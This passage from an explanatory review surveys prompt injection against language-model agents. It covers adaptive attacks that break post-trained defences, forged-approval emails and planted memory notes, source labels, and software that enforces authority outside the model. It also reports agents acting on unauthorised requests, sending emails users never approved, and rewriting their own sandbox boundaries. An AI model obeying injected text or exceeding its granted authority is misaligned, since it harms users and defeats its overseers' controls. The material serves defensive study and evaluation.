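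A model also has to learn different things for refusal and for source ranking. The warning tag marks a kind of content, so a dangerous passage should get the same tag wherever it appears, whereas a source label has to change how the model treats the same words. Ordinary web text contains many examples of harmful content, but few in which the same sentence should be obeyed from one source and ignored from another. Adding source labels to that text would therefore not give the model the examples it needs, in which the label conflicts with the style.

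The comparison with refusal is closest when a customer fine-tunes a model that already has a hierarchy. Mathematics problems, for example, usually contain a single instruction, so training on them gives the model no practice at ignoring a lower-ranked one. The refusal experiments make some erosion plausible and suggest that mixing in a few examples of conflicting instructions from the original hierarchy training could limit it. Measuring how often injections succeed before and after the same benign fine-tuning would show whether a hierarchy erodes as refusals do.

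## How post-trained hierarchies hold up under attack

On the agent benchmark AgentDojo, a fixed set of attacks succeeded against the post-trained model Meta-SecAlign only 2 per cent of the time. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested the same model in the same setting with attacks that adapted to it, and 96 per cent succeeded. The paper tested 12 defences. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12.

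### Why static and adaptive tests disagree

A static test estimates an average. If the test contains *n* attacks, and s(a) is the chance that the model obeys attack a, then

static rate = [s(a₁) + s(a₂) + … + s(aₙ)] / n.

An adaptive attacker needs only one attack that works, so the result approaches the highest s(a) among the attacks they can find within a given budget.

Suppose there are 1,000 ways to write the newsletter request on the composting page, and the agent obeys 20 of them. Testing a random sample of them would give an attack success rate of about 2 per cent. An attacker who learns from each failure can search for one of the 20 and then use it every time.

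A low attack success rate on a static test shows mainly that the model resists known attacks, though a high rate does prove that the defence is weak. Nasr and colleagues add that public collections of attacks are small, so a defence trained on similar examples can easily overfit to them. Static tests can still show whether a new version of a model has become worse at resisting old attacks.

A successful adaptive attack proves that a defense has a weakness, but a failed one shows only that this attacker didn't find any within this budget. Nasr and colleagues write that an evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken". On a selected subset of their scenarios, an automated attack succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while human participants collectively succeeded in every case, so testing with the automated attack alone would have made nearly a third of those cases look safe.

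Neither kind of test identifies the cause of a failure. The 12 defences included four separate filters that screen text for attacks and do not use an instruction hierarchy. Adaptive attacks got past one of these filters 71 per cent of the time and the other three more than 90 per cent. Failure under adaptive attack is therefore not specific to role tags or rankings of instructions.

Nasr and colleagues draw a lesson from image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of weak attacks also failed. Classifiers became meaningfully robust only when the attacks were optimised during training, and then only against the kinds of attack used. OpenAI's IH-Challenge also used attacks that adapted during training, and the company has since applied a similar approach to its main models.

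### OpenAI's GPT-6 models

GPT-Red is an automated attacker that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections. It succeeded in 84 per cent of test scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13 per cent for human testers. OpenAI then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6 and, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), scaled up this training for GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model in the GPT-6 family. The table shows how Astra performed, including as the model behind "dots", OpenAI's always-on personal agents.

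| Test | Did the attacks adapt to the model? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injections from GPT-Red | Not stated | Resisted 99.99 per cent |
| Indirect injections from GPT-Red | Not stated | Resisted 99.79 per cent |
| Gray Swan's collection of 1,810 attacks | No | 8.5 per cent success within 15 attempts |
| Emails sent to dots in bulk | Written for dots, but not revised | No successes in 16,600 emails |
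| Emails to dots, revised after each attempt | Yes | No successes in 2,638 attempts |

The first two scores may overstate Astra's robustness, since GPT-Red's approach also produced attacks for Astra's training. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, supplied attacks from its public competitions. In one competition, people could revise their attacks (analysed in Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and that no model resisted them all. For Astra's test, Gray Swan used a fixed selection of attacks, so nobody could revise them during the test.

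Gray Swan's attacks seem to have been harder for Astra to resist than GPT-Red's. The chance of at least one success in 15 attempts can't exceed 15 times the average chance per attempt, so Astra's 8.5 per cent on the Gray Swan collection implies an average of at least 0.57 per cent per attempt. That is more than twice the 0.21 per cent in OpenAI's own indirect test, but the scenarios also differed, so the type of attack may not explain the whole gap. Astra was a large improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, which had a rate of 27.0 per cent on the Gray Swan collection.

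The test with revised emails is the most demanding of the five. The attacker knew the agent's task, tools and rules for asking the user's permission, and it could see how the agent responded. None of its 2,638 attempts succeeded, but they came from 100 chains of revisions. If each chain counts as one trial, the true success rate could be as high as about 3 per cent of chains, with 95 per cent confidence. If all the attempts were independent, the limit would be about 0.11 per cent of attempts. Dots also follow a special confirmation policy, so the result doesn't measure the model's instruction hierarchy alone.

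Human testers found weaknesses in dots. OpenAI updated the confirmation policy in response and retested some of the scenarios, but acknowledges that known vulnerabilities remain. It says that exploiting them typically took considerable preparation and either very permissive user requests or advanced techniques. These results apply to GPT-6. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2, which is covered in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

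#### The score for GPT-6 Sol

OpenAI also released GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model, and reports "substantial improvements" in its resistance to injection. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives scores of 99.99 per cent on direct injection and 97.13 per cent on indirect injection. The second figure comes from a blog's analysis of OpenAI's card. OpenAI used the same type of test as it did for Astra, but doesn't state whether the attacks adapted to Sol.

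The indirect score may be unreliable. Cross also gives 95.80 per cent for GPT-6 Luna, the smallest model in the family. But TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the older GPT-5.6 Luna an attack success rate of 2.94 per cent, equivalent to a score of 97.06. If both figures are right and the tests are comparable, Luna got worse, which contradicts OpenAI's statement that both new models improved substantially.

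### One hundred attempts

A score of 97.13 per cent means that 2.87 per cent of attacks succeed. If an agent meets 100 attempts, each independent and with that chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9713¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.946,

or about 95 per cent. The agent should expect to obey about three of them. At Astra's score of 99.79 per cent, the same calculation gives 19 per cent. For an agent that reads hundreds of emails or web pages, small differences near the top of the scale can matter a great deal.

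Independence is doubtful, however, because the score averages over situations that may differ greatly in difficulty. In the most extreme case, all attacks would succeed in 2.87 per cent of situations and fail in the rest. An agent that faced 100 attacks in one randomly chosen situation would then have only a 2.87 per cent chance of obeying any of them. The score would be the same in this case as in the independent one.

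Results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 show that real attempts can be far from independent. According to SuperAlign, adaptive attacks on the model as it operated a desktop computer succeeded about 18 per cent of the time on one attempt and nearly 80 per cent of the time within 200. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached 80 per cent after eight and practically 100 per cent long before 200. Some scenarios evidently resisted even repeated attacks.

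An attacker who learns from failures may also do better than the calculation for independent attempts suggests, because the chance of success can rise with each attempt. Copies of a model share its weaknesses, so an attack that works on one user's agent may work on many others. TechRepublic cautions that OpenAI's percentages describe attacks in test environments and are not probabilities of a breach in actual use.

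### Anthropic's and Google's models

Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.2, its newest general model, has a section on prompt injection in agents, which is listed in the contents of Mowshowitz's (2026) review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. For earlier models, Digital Applied (2026) cites the Fable 5 card, which gives Fable 5 an adaptive attack success rate of 0.41 per cent in coding, compared with 2.09 per cent for Opus 4.8. The test allowed 200 attempts per scenario. These figures may not apply to Fable 5.2.

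Assessments of that generation differ. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, had the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concludes that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections. These findings could both be right, because Mythos 5 did better than one earlier model and worse than another on Anthropic's coding and computer-use tests.

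Results for one model can also vary greatly with the tools it uses. SuperAlign reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, though it performed much worse on the desktop. Its training may have generalised poorly from one kind of tool to another, or the desktop may have given attackers more opportunities.

Some low attack success rates depend on safeguards outside the model. In a comparison of developers' published results, VentureBeat reports a rate of 31.5 per cent for an Anthropic browser agent without safeguards and 0.5 per cent with them. The higher figure is better evidence about the model's own instruction hierarchy, although the lower one matters more to a user.

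Google published no injection figures for the model in that comparison and claimed only "increased resistance". The comparison predates Gemini 4, so it can't show how Gemini 4 performs or whether Google tested it with adaptive attacks.

### Source labels in an agent's memory

The strongest evidence that control added after pretraining can work comes from a test of agents that remember information between sessions. In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Motwani (2026) had six models act as office assistants across 60 simulated sessions. Each model read outside documents containing 150 planted items, such as a false bank account for a supplier. An attack succeeded if an item later caused a wrong action, such as a payment to the false account.

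In one condition, the agent's notes carried no record of their source. In another, the model saw a label on each note marking it as trusted (from the user) or untrusted (from a document). The software didn't enforce these labels, so any protection depended on how the model responded to them. The last column of the table shows how often the model acted on an untrusted note when it had no trusted one.

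| Model | Attack success without labels (per cent) | With labels (per cent) | Acted on an untrusted note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93 | 67 | 347 of 349 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43 | 0 | 0 of 275 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41 | 1 | 19 of 196 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28 | 15 | 145 of 214 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23 | 0 | 0 of 197 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 of 94 |

Labels alone reduced attack success to 0 or 1 per cent for four of the five hosted models, although Claude Haiku's rate was already almost that low without them. Motwani didn't retrain any of the models to use the labels. If their developers taught them to distrust outside text only in post-training, that training was strong enough to work in an unfamiliar format.

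Llama's poor result came mainly from cases where it had only an untrusted note and used it instead of asking the user. When a trusted note was also available, every model that used a note chose the trusted one, in all 990 cases. Llama's error is therefore closer to poor judgement about missing information than to obeying the wrong source.

Unlike a reserved role token, the words "trusted" and "untrusted" also have ordinary meanings that a model could have learned in pretraining, so the models may have responded to those meanings. But Llama presumably learned them too and still acted on nearly every untrusted note. Learning what a label means is evidently not enough, and post-training may determine whether a model follows it. Motwani considers vendors' training a plausible reason for the hosted models' better results but didn't test this. Luna and Terra both come from OpenAI, so the choice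 of vendor can't explain all the differences in results.

The test provides limited evidence about prompt injection for two reasons. Many of the planted items were false facts, and only Llama and Luna followed any planted standing instructions when there were no labels. The attacks were also simple and fixed, so Motwani treats the success rates as lower bounds. Given Meta-SecAlign's rise from 2 to 96 per cent, a rate of zero on fixed attacks is weak evidence that the labels would stop a determined attacker.

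Other results for labels are mixed. Motwani cites a study of seven models in which labels in the prompt cut unauthorised actions from about half of cases to a few per cent. Motwani also cites a smaller study in which an "unverified" tag gave little or unreliable protection.

### Untrusted text in the tool role

If models reliably gave tool text the least authority, developers could protect an application by putting any untrusted text in a tool message. Researchers tried this in a small 2026 experiment with seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models acted as judges, marking answers to mathematics problems, scoring chat responses from 1 to 10, or choosing the better of two responses. The attacker supplied the text being judged and tried to get an undeserved favourable verdict.

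The researchers compared the tool role with ordinary user messages. For each layout, automated attackers ran 18 searches and revised their text over seven rounds. This adapted the attacks to the layout, but each finished attack had to work unchanged on every question.

Moving the text into the tool role did not broadly improve robustness. On the mathematics task it usually made attacks more successful, the opposite of what an instruction hierarchy should do. Results on the other tasks varied by model. For GPT-5.4 on mathematics, a quarter of the searches produced attacks that succeeded at least 97 per cent of the time when the text was in the tool role. The 97 per cent figure fell to 86 per cent with warnings not to trust the tool text, and to zero when the researchers put the text in a user message and the warning in the system message.

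The researchers suggest that models learn to rely on tools because search results and program outputs are usually accurate in training. The problem would then be misplaced trust in facts, as when GPT-5.4 changed trivia answers in response to a note attributed to a verified source. This explanation would also cast some doubt on the timing claim, because models learn to use tools mainly in post-training, so the habit that weakened the hierarchy would be about as recent as the hierarchy itself.

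The finding may not extend to ordinary agents, because the tool calls were artificial and most of the models answered without extended reasoning. When the researchers replayed the mathematics attacks on GPT-5.4-mini with more reasoning, attacks through the tool role no longer succeeded more often than those in user messages, but they still succeeded 27 per cent of the time.

### What the results can say about timing

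No developer or researcher in these tests reports teaching a model its instruction hierarchy during pretraining. The tests can therefore show how strong a hierarchy added later is, but not whether it would have been stronger if the model had learned it earlier. Learning the hierarchy late could explain Meta-SecAlign's collapse, but training data that was too uniform or an architecture that doesn't separate sources could explain it equally well.

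Astra's scores and the hosted models' response to source labels count against the strong claim that habits from pretraining always prevail, so late training can't produce robust control. However, OpenAI says its alignment work on Astra ranged from the composition of the pretraining data to reinforcement learning. It credits adversarial training for the resistance to injection but doesn't report how much the changes to pretraining contributed.

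A hierarchy could still take more training to teach if it is added late, as in the toy calculation about labels and style. A company with enough computing power and a good automated attacker might overcome that disadvantage, but the finished model's score would not reveal the extra training. Researchers would have to compare how much training early and late versions needed to reach the same resistance to adaptive attacks. A static test might not separate the two versions, because both could score close to 100 per cent. An adaptive test could also hide a difference if it allowed enough attempts to break both, so the number of attempts each version withstood would be more informative than a single success rate.

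## What this implies for defences

Developers could respond to prompt injection by improving post-training, teaching models during pretraining to distinguish sources of text, or using ordinary software to limit what a model may do. The first two rely on different parts of the argument that control added after pretraining is weaker. Better post-training should work if the main problem is that training examples rarely include conflicts between role tags and cues learned in pretraining. Teaching source distinctions during pretraining is worthwhile only if the absence of role tags from pretraining text matters in itself. Limiting the model with software requires neither premise, only that attackers will sometimes mislead the model.

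### Better post-training

Supporters of better post-training expect a model to rely on role tags once it has seen enough varied examples in which the right answer can be determined only from the tag. The main objection is that the model may learn to recognise known attacks instead of learning to identify where text comes from.

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) reports a case in which a defended model, Meta-SecAlign-70B, went beyond the user's request more often than the Llama model it came from. Each model acted as an email assistant whose user had asked only for a summary, so it should not have sent anything. When an email falsely claimed that the assistant already had permission to reply, Meta-SecAlign sent a reply 88.2 per cent of the time, compared with 54.0 per cent for the Llama model. With a neutral sentence in place of the false claim,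 the rates were 85.1 and 49.8 per cent, so the claim itself made little difference.

Yet neither Llama nor Meta-SecAlign sent any email in response to 4,300 more conventional injections from a public competition. Resisting those attacks evidently didn't require a general understanding of who can authorise an action. Defence training also made the model worse at reporting attacks. When the researchers asked for a warning about suspicious content, Llama flagged 89.8 per cent of these injections, while the defence-trained Meta-SecAlign flagged 54.6 per cent.

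#### Lost content

A model can resist an injected instruction by treating it as ordinary text or by leaving it out. An attack success rate doesn't distinguish the two, even though leaving text out is a mistake in a task like translation. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that distinguishes them. In one task, the model has to list the universities named in a document, which includes an inserted question about another university. A model that obeys the insertion answers the question, one that treats it as data adds the university to the list, and one that ignores it lists only the universities in the original document.

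They define two scores:

security = 1 − (share of outputs that obey the insertion)

fidelity = 1 − (share of outputs that ignore the insertion)

None of the 48 configurations tested on 1,168 examples scored high on both. The table shows results for several defences, in per cent. DefensiveTokens adds a few trained tokens to the input. The rows may not add up to 100, because a model can both translate a question and answer it, and some outputs fit none of the categories.

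| Model | Obeyed | Ignored | Processed as data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1 | 7.7 | 50.2 |
| with ASIDE | 5.7 | 24.7 | 39.6 |
| with ISE | 14.0 | 20.3 | 53.6 |
| with Meta-SecAlign | 0.7 | 26.1 | 67.0 |
| with DefensiveTokens | 1.9 | 53.7 | 37.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.2 | 3.5 | 57.1 |
| with Meta-SecAlign | 0.7 | 29.0 | 70.1 |

For the larger Llama model, Meta-SecAlign raised security from 47.8 to 99.3 per cent and lowered fidelity from 96.5 to 71.0 per cent. The drop in fidelity makes the defence look more harmful than it is, because fidelity penalises outputs that ignore the inserted text but not outputs that obey it and abandon the task. A model that attackers can easily hijack may therefore still score high on fidelity. Meta-SecAlign increased the share of outputs that processed the inserted text as data by 13 points.

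DefensiveTokens made the smaller Llama model almost as secure as Meta-SecAlign did, but with the drawback that it worked mostly by making the model drop text. Among the examples where undefended Llama had obeyed the insertion, Meta-SecAlign processed the insertion as data in 54.0 per cent of cases, compared with 26.8 per cent for Llama with DefensiveTokens.

Models also omit content when the insertion arrives in a tool's output. In 252 agent scenarios, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash resisted every attack, but their fidelity ranged from 53.2 to 72.6 per cent. Meta-SecAlign-70B had 98.0 per cent security and only 31.7 per cent fidelity. Undefended Llama 3.3 70B had a fidelity of 44.0 per cent, so defence training accounts for only part of the loss.

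More post-training can recover some of the lost content. Hermon and colleagues trained Meta-SecAlign-8B further on pairs of responses that ranked processing the insertion above ignoring it, and ignoring it above obeying it. They left document editing out of this training to test whether the effect would transfer. On document editing, the share of insertions that the model processed as data rose from 43.2 to 80.6 per cent, while the share it obeyed stayed near 1 per cent. This supports the view that the content of the examples matters more than their timing, at least for this loss of content. However, the attacks were fixed, so we can infer little from this result about robustness to a determined attacker.

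High reasoning effort also raised security by 12.6 points on average and lowered fidelity by only 0.9 points, so security can improve with little loss of content.

How much lost content is acceptable depends on the application. Suppose a system must either keep or drop a suspicious passage, and α is the probability that the passage is unsafe. Hermon and colleagues show that dropping it is better when

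α > C_fid / (C_fid + C_sec),

where C_fid is the cost of losing legitimate text and C_sec is the cost of a successful attack. If losing a sentence from a translation costs nine times as much as an attack, the translator should drop the passage only if it is more than 90 per cent likely to be unsafe. For an agent that makes payments, an attack might cost 99 times as much as a lost sentence, which puts the threshold at 1 per cent. A model trained to one fixed level of suspicion would suit at most one of these uses.

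### Source distinctions in pretraining

No public model appears to have learned to rank sources during pretraining, so the case for teaching source distinctions at that stage rests on proposals. Several researchers have suggested extending embedding-based labels to pretraining. In the online discussion of role confusion, one participant proposed giving each role its own set of tokens and phasing these in after pretraining, starting with the first assistant training examples, or possibly earlier. The same person later doubted that this would achieve much, because a model that quotes an injection in its reasoning would translate it into trusted tokens, and the injection's meaning can influence the model's decisions anyway.

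The most basic obstacle is labelling. Software can easily record which website a document came from, but a forum thread contains questions, answers, quotations and jokes from many people, none of whom is the "user" or the "tool" of a later conversation. Someone would have to decide how to map these speakers to a model's roles, then label an enormous amount of text.

Cost is another obstacle, because a fair test of timing requires at least two pretraining runs, whereas a research group can try a new post-training recipe on a released model. Small models would make the test cheaper, but the results may not carry over to larger ones, since some effects in the early safety training experiments changed with model size and the amount of data.

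Roles also change faster than developers can repeat pretraining. Developers added tool and reasoning tags after the first chat models, and researchers have since suggested separate roles for an agent's plans and for its evaluations of its own work. A set of roles fixed in pretraining could soon be out of date, and developers would have to add new ones in post-training. The earlier training might still help if the model had learned to check labels in general, but nobody has shown that it would.

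Even in a successful version, nothing in the architecture would force the model's decisions to respect the labels. Pant and colleagues classify such segment markers as "soft" for this reason, so their theorem would still apply.

### Enforcing authority outside the model

If the model might always be misled, a conventional program can control its access to tools. An agent misled by a command on a web page could still try to send an email, but the program would block it. Pant and colleagues compare the problem with the history of buffer overflows, in which attackers get a computer to run data as code. Engineers took roughly three decades to contain these attacks, using protections in hardware, operating systems and programming languages, because no single measure was enough.

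#### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues proposed an early system of this kind, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). *Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes CaMeL as enforcing a provable policy over what tools may do and how data may flow between them. For example, such a policy could prevent text on a web page from determining who receives an email. The guarantee holds even if the page misleads the model, because the model doesn't make the final decision.

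The proof covers only the agent's tool calls. A page could still distort what the agent tells the user, and a user who acts on a false summary may do the damage the policy prevented the agent from doing.

#### Composable Trust

Shkolnikov's system also puts authority in code, and applies it to every source the model reads. Each source has a fixed rank, from the operator's instructions at the top through the user's request and retrieved documents to web pages at the bottom. Software assigns the rank according to how the text arrived, so nothing in the text can change it. When the system combines several inputs, the result takes the lowest rank among them:

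r = min(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ).

The software allows an action only if every input controlling it has a high enough rank. Suppose the four ranks are 4, 3, 2 and 1, and sending an email requires a rank of at least 3. If the user asks the agent to email a colleague a summary of the composting page, the user's request controls the action and has a rank of 3, so the software allows the email. If an instruction on the page tells the agent to send a copy to someone else, the controlling input has a rank of 1, so the software blocks the action. Combining that instruction with the user's request doesn't help the attacker, because the software uses the lower of the two ranks.

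Shkolnikov proved that no lower-ranked source can change the system's task or authorise an action. A program checked all 8,729 configurations of a bounded size and found no exception. The result extends to larger configurations because adding an input to a minimum can never raise it. The proof assumes that the software labels every input correctly and that nobody has tampered with the software.

The proof does not cover the text that the model writes. To protect this text, the system has the model rewrite lower-ranked text as plain statements without commands, and then wraps each source in a labelled block. Both steps rely on the model following instructions, so any weakness in its post-trained hierarchy affects them too. Shkolnikov could therefore only measure how well they work, using an unmodified Gemma 4 26B model.

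| Property | Result | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-ranked text authorises an action | Never | Proof |
| Injections resisted without the system | 27 per cent | Measured on new examples |
| Injections resisted with the system | 94 per cent (88 to 97) | Measured on new examples |
| Injections resisted under adaptive attack | 87 per cent (70 to 95) | Measured on 30 scenarios per type of attacker |
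| Quality on ordinary tasks | 96 per cent of the original | Measured on 30 tasks |

The brackets give 95 per cent confidence intervals. The adaptive interval contains the static result, so the tests can't show whether adapting the attacks made any difference. They also can't rule out a resistance as low as 70 per cent. The attackers had a small search budget, and the attacks that broke most of the defences Nasr and colleagues tested were far more extensive. The loss in quality is just as uncertain, since the model did only one fewer of the 30 tasks well (22 instead of 23).

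In one of the failures, the model was supposed to summarise the relationship between two characters but followed an injected request to write a haiku instead. Shkolnikov points out that a failure like this changes only the answer and triggers no action. A haiku does little harm, but the same kind of failure could put a false bank account number in a summary that someone will use to make a payment.

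### Text that misinforms without commanding

External enforcement works best when an agent has no legitimate reason to let untrusted text affect its actions. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe an email that requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. That statement is a factual claim rather than a command, and the agent needs to know whether it is true. A system that never lets an email influence a payment will block genuine approvals along with false ones.

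They formalise this with two situations that look identical to the agent, one with a genuine approval and one with a forged approval. The agent must act with the same probability p in both, so it accepts the forged approval with probability p and rejects the genuine one with probability 1 − p. These two error rates always add up to one, and no training, early or late, can lower the sum.

An agent can distinguish a genuine approval from a fake one if it has better evidence, such as confirmation from the department head. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their proof doesn't show how often an agent will lack such a check. In Shkolnikov's system, an input can gain rank only through a token that arrives separately and can't be forged in the text. Genuine approvals can therefore get through, as long as the organisation has set up a way to issue the tokens.

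Current models handle false claims of authority badly. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had an automated attacker revise emails to Claude Sonnet 4.6 until the model sent a message that the user hadn't authorised. The attacker succeeded in 96.7 per cent of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67 per cent for unrevised emails. The best emails also worked unchanged on GPT-5.4 in 63.3 per cent of cases. Since the user had asked the assistant only to read, a program that withheld the sending tool would have stopped all these attacks.

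Agents also exceed their authority when no attacker is involved. The researchers gave models messages that combined a request within the agent's authority with one that required the user's approval. GPT-5.2 acted on the unauthorised request in 65 per cent of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6 per cent. When the user had stated the limit explicitly, the rates fell to 12 per cent for GPT-5.2 and zero for the other two. Clearer instructions from the user can therefore prevent some failures that seem to result from a weak instruction hierarchy.

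### Official advice

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises developers to plan for injections that succeed. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with special privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using them. Programmers can normally repair such a program, but David C argues that a language model may never be fully repairable, because it makes no inherent distinction between instructions and data. His argument is based on the architecture, so it applies regardless of when the model learned its roles.

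The NCSC therefore gives priority to conventional software that limits what the system can do. David C recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An agent reading email from strangers would then have no access to tools that a stranger shouldn't use. Training the model and marking untrusted text can make attacks harder, and logs of failed tool calls may reveal an attacker who is still experimenting. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may need to avoid using a language model for the task.

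These restrictions can make agents much less useful. According to The Record, the NCSC mentioned a solution whose author acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) ranked prompt injection as the greatest security risk for language model applications for the third year in a row, though recorded incidents are still relatively few. SC Media summarises controls that OWASP recommended before the 2026 edition, including narrow permissions, human approval for risky actions, labels on external content, and application code between the model and its tools. Most of these would work the same way whether or not the timing claim is true. The exception is labels, which help only if the model has learned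 to act on them.

External controls can fail too. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports a talk by Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor. Fogel said that in some attacks, lists of approved commands made the attacker's work easier because they already included the commands the agent needed. In others, the agent's own output changed the boundaries of the sandbox meant to contain it, so a control is external to the model only if the model can't rewrite its rules.

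Fogel also discussed a popular rule of thumb that an agent working without human approval should have at most two of three things: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. He considers it helpful for limiting damage but not a complete defence, since researchers have demonstrated attacks on agents with only two of the three.

### Trust and source

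OpenAI's Model Spec gives tool messages no authority by default, but tool text is often the most accurate information a model has. If a user says today is Tuesday but the calendar returns Wednesday, the model should believe the calendar. If an entry in the same calendar tells the model to forward the user's email, the model should not obey it.

One researcher in the online discussion of role confusion objected that the tool role combines two kinds of information: where text came from and how far to trust it. The result of a calculation usually deserves more trust than a user's guess, while a file from a stranger may deserve very little, yet both carry the tool tag. The researcher also blamed training in which tools are nearly always reliable. The same explanation was offered for the tool role's failure to protect models acting as judges.

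Shkolnikov's system partly separates trust from source. One configuration ranks a user's request above data the same user has pasted, so text from one person can have different levels of authority. But the system also uses this ranking to settle factual disagreements between sources. In 40 test cases where retrieved documents and web pages disagreed, it followed the higher-ranked source every time. In practice, the retrieved document could be years out of date and the web page correct.

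The researcher who raised the objection doubts that separate labels for source and trust would be enough to solve this, although several models responded well to the words "trusted" and "untrusted" in Motwani's memory test. Almost any tool that reads the web could return a hostile page, so a cautious developer would mark nearly everything as untrusted, and the label would add little information beyond the tool tag. A single page can also contain both accurate advice on composting and a command to the agent. One label for the whole page doesn't separate the advice, which the model should believe, from the command, which it should ignore.
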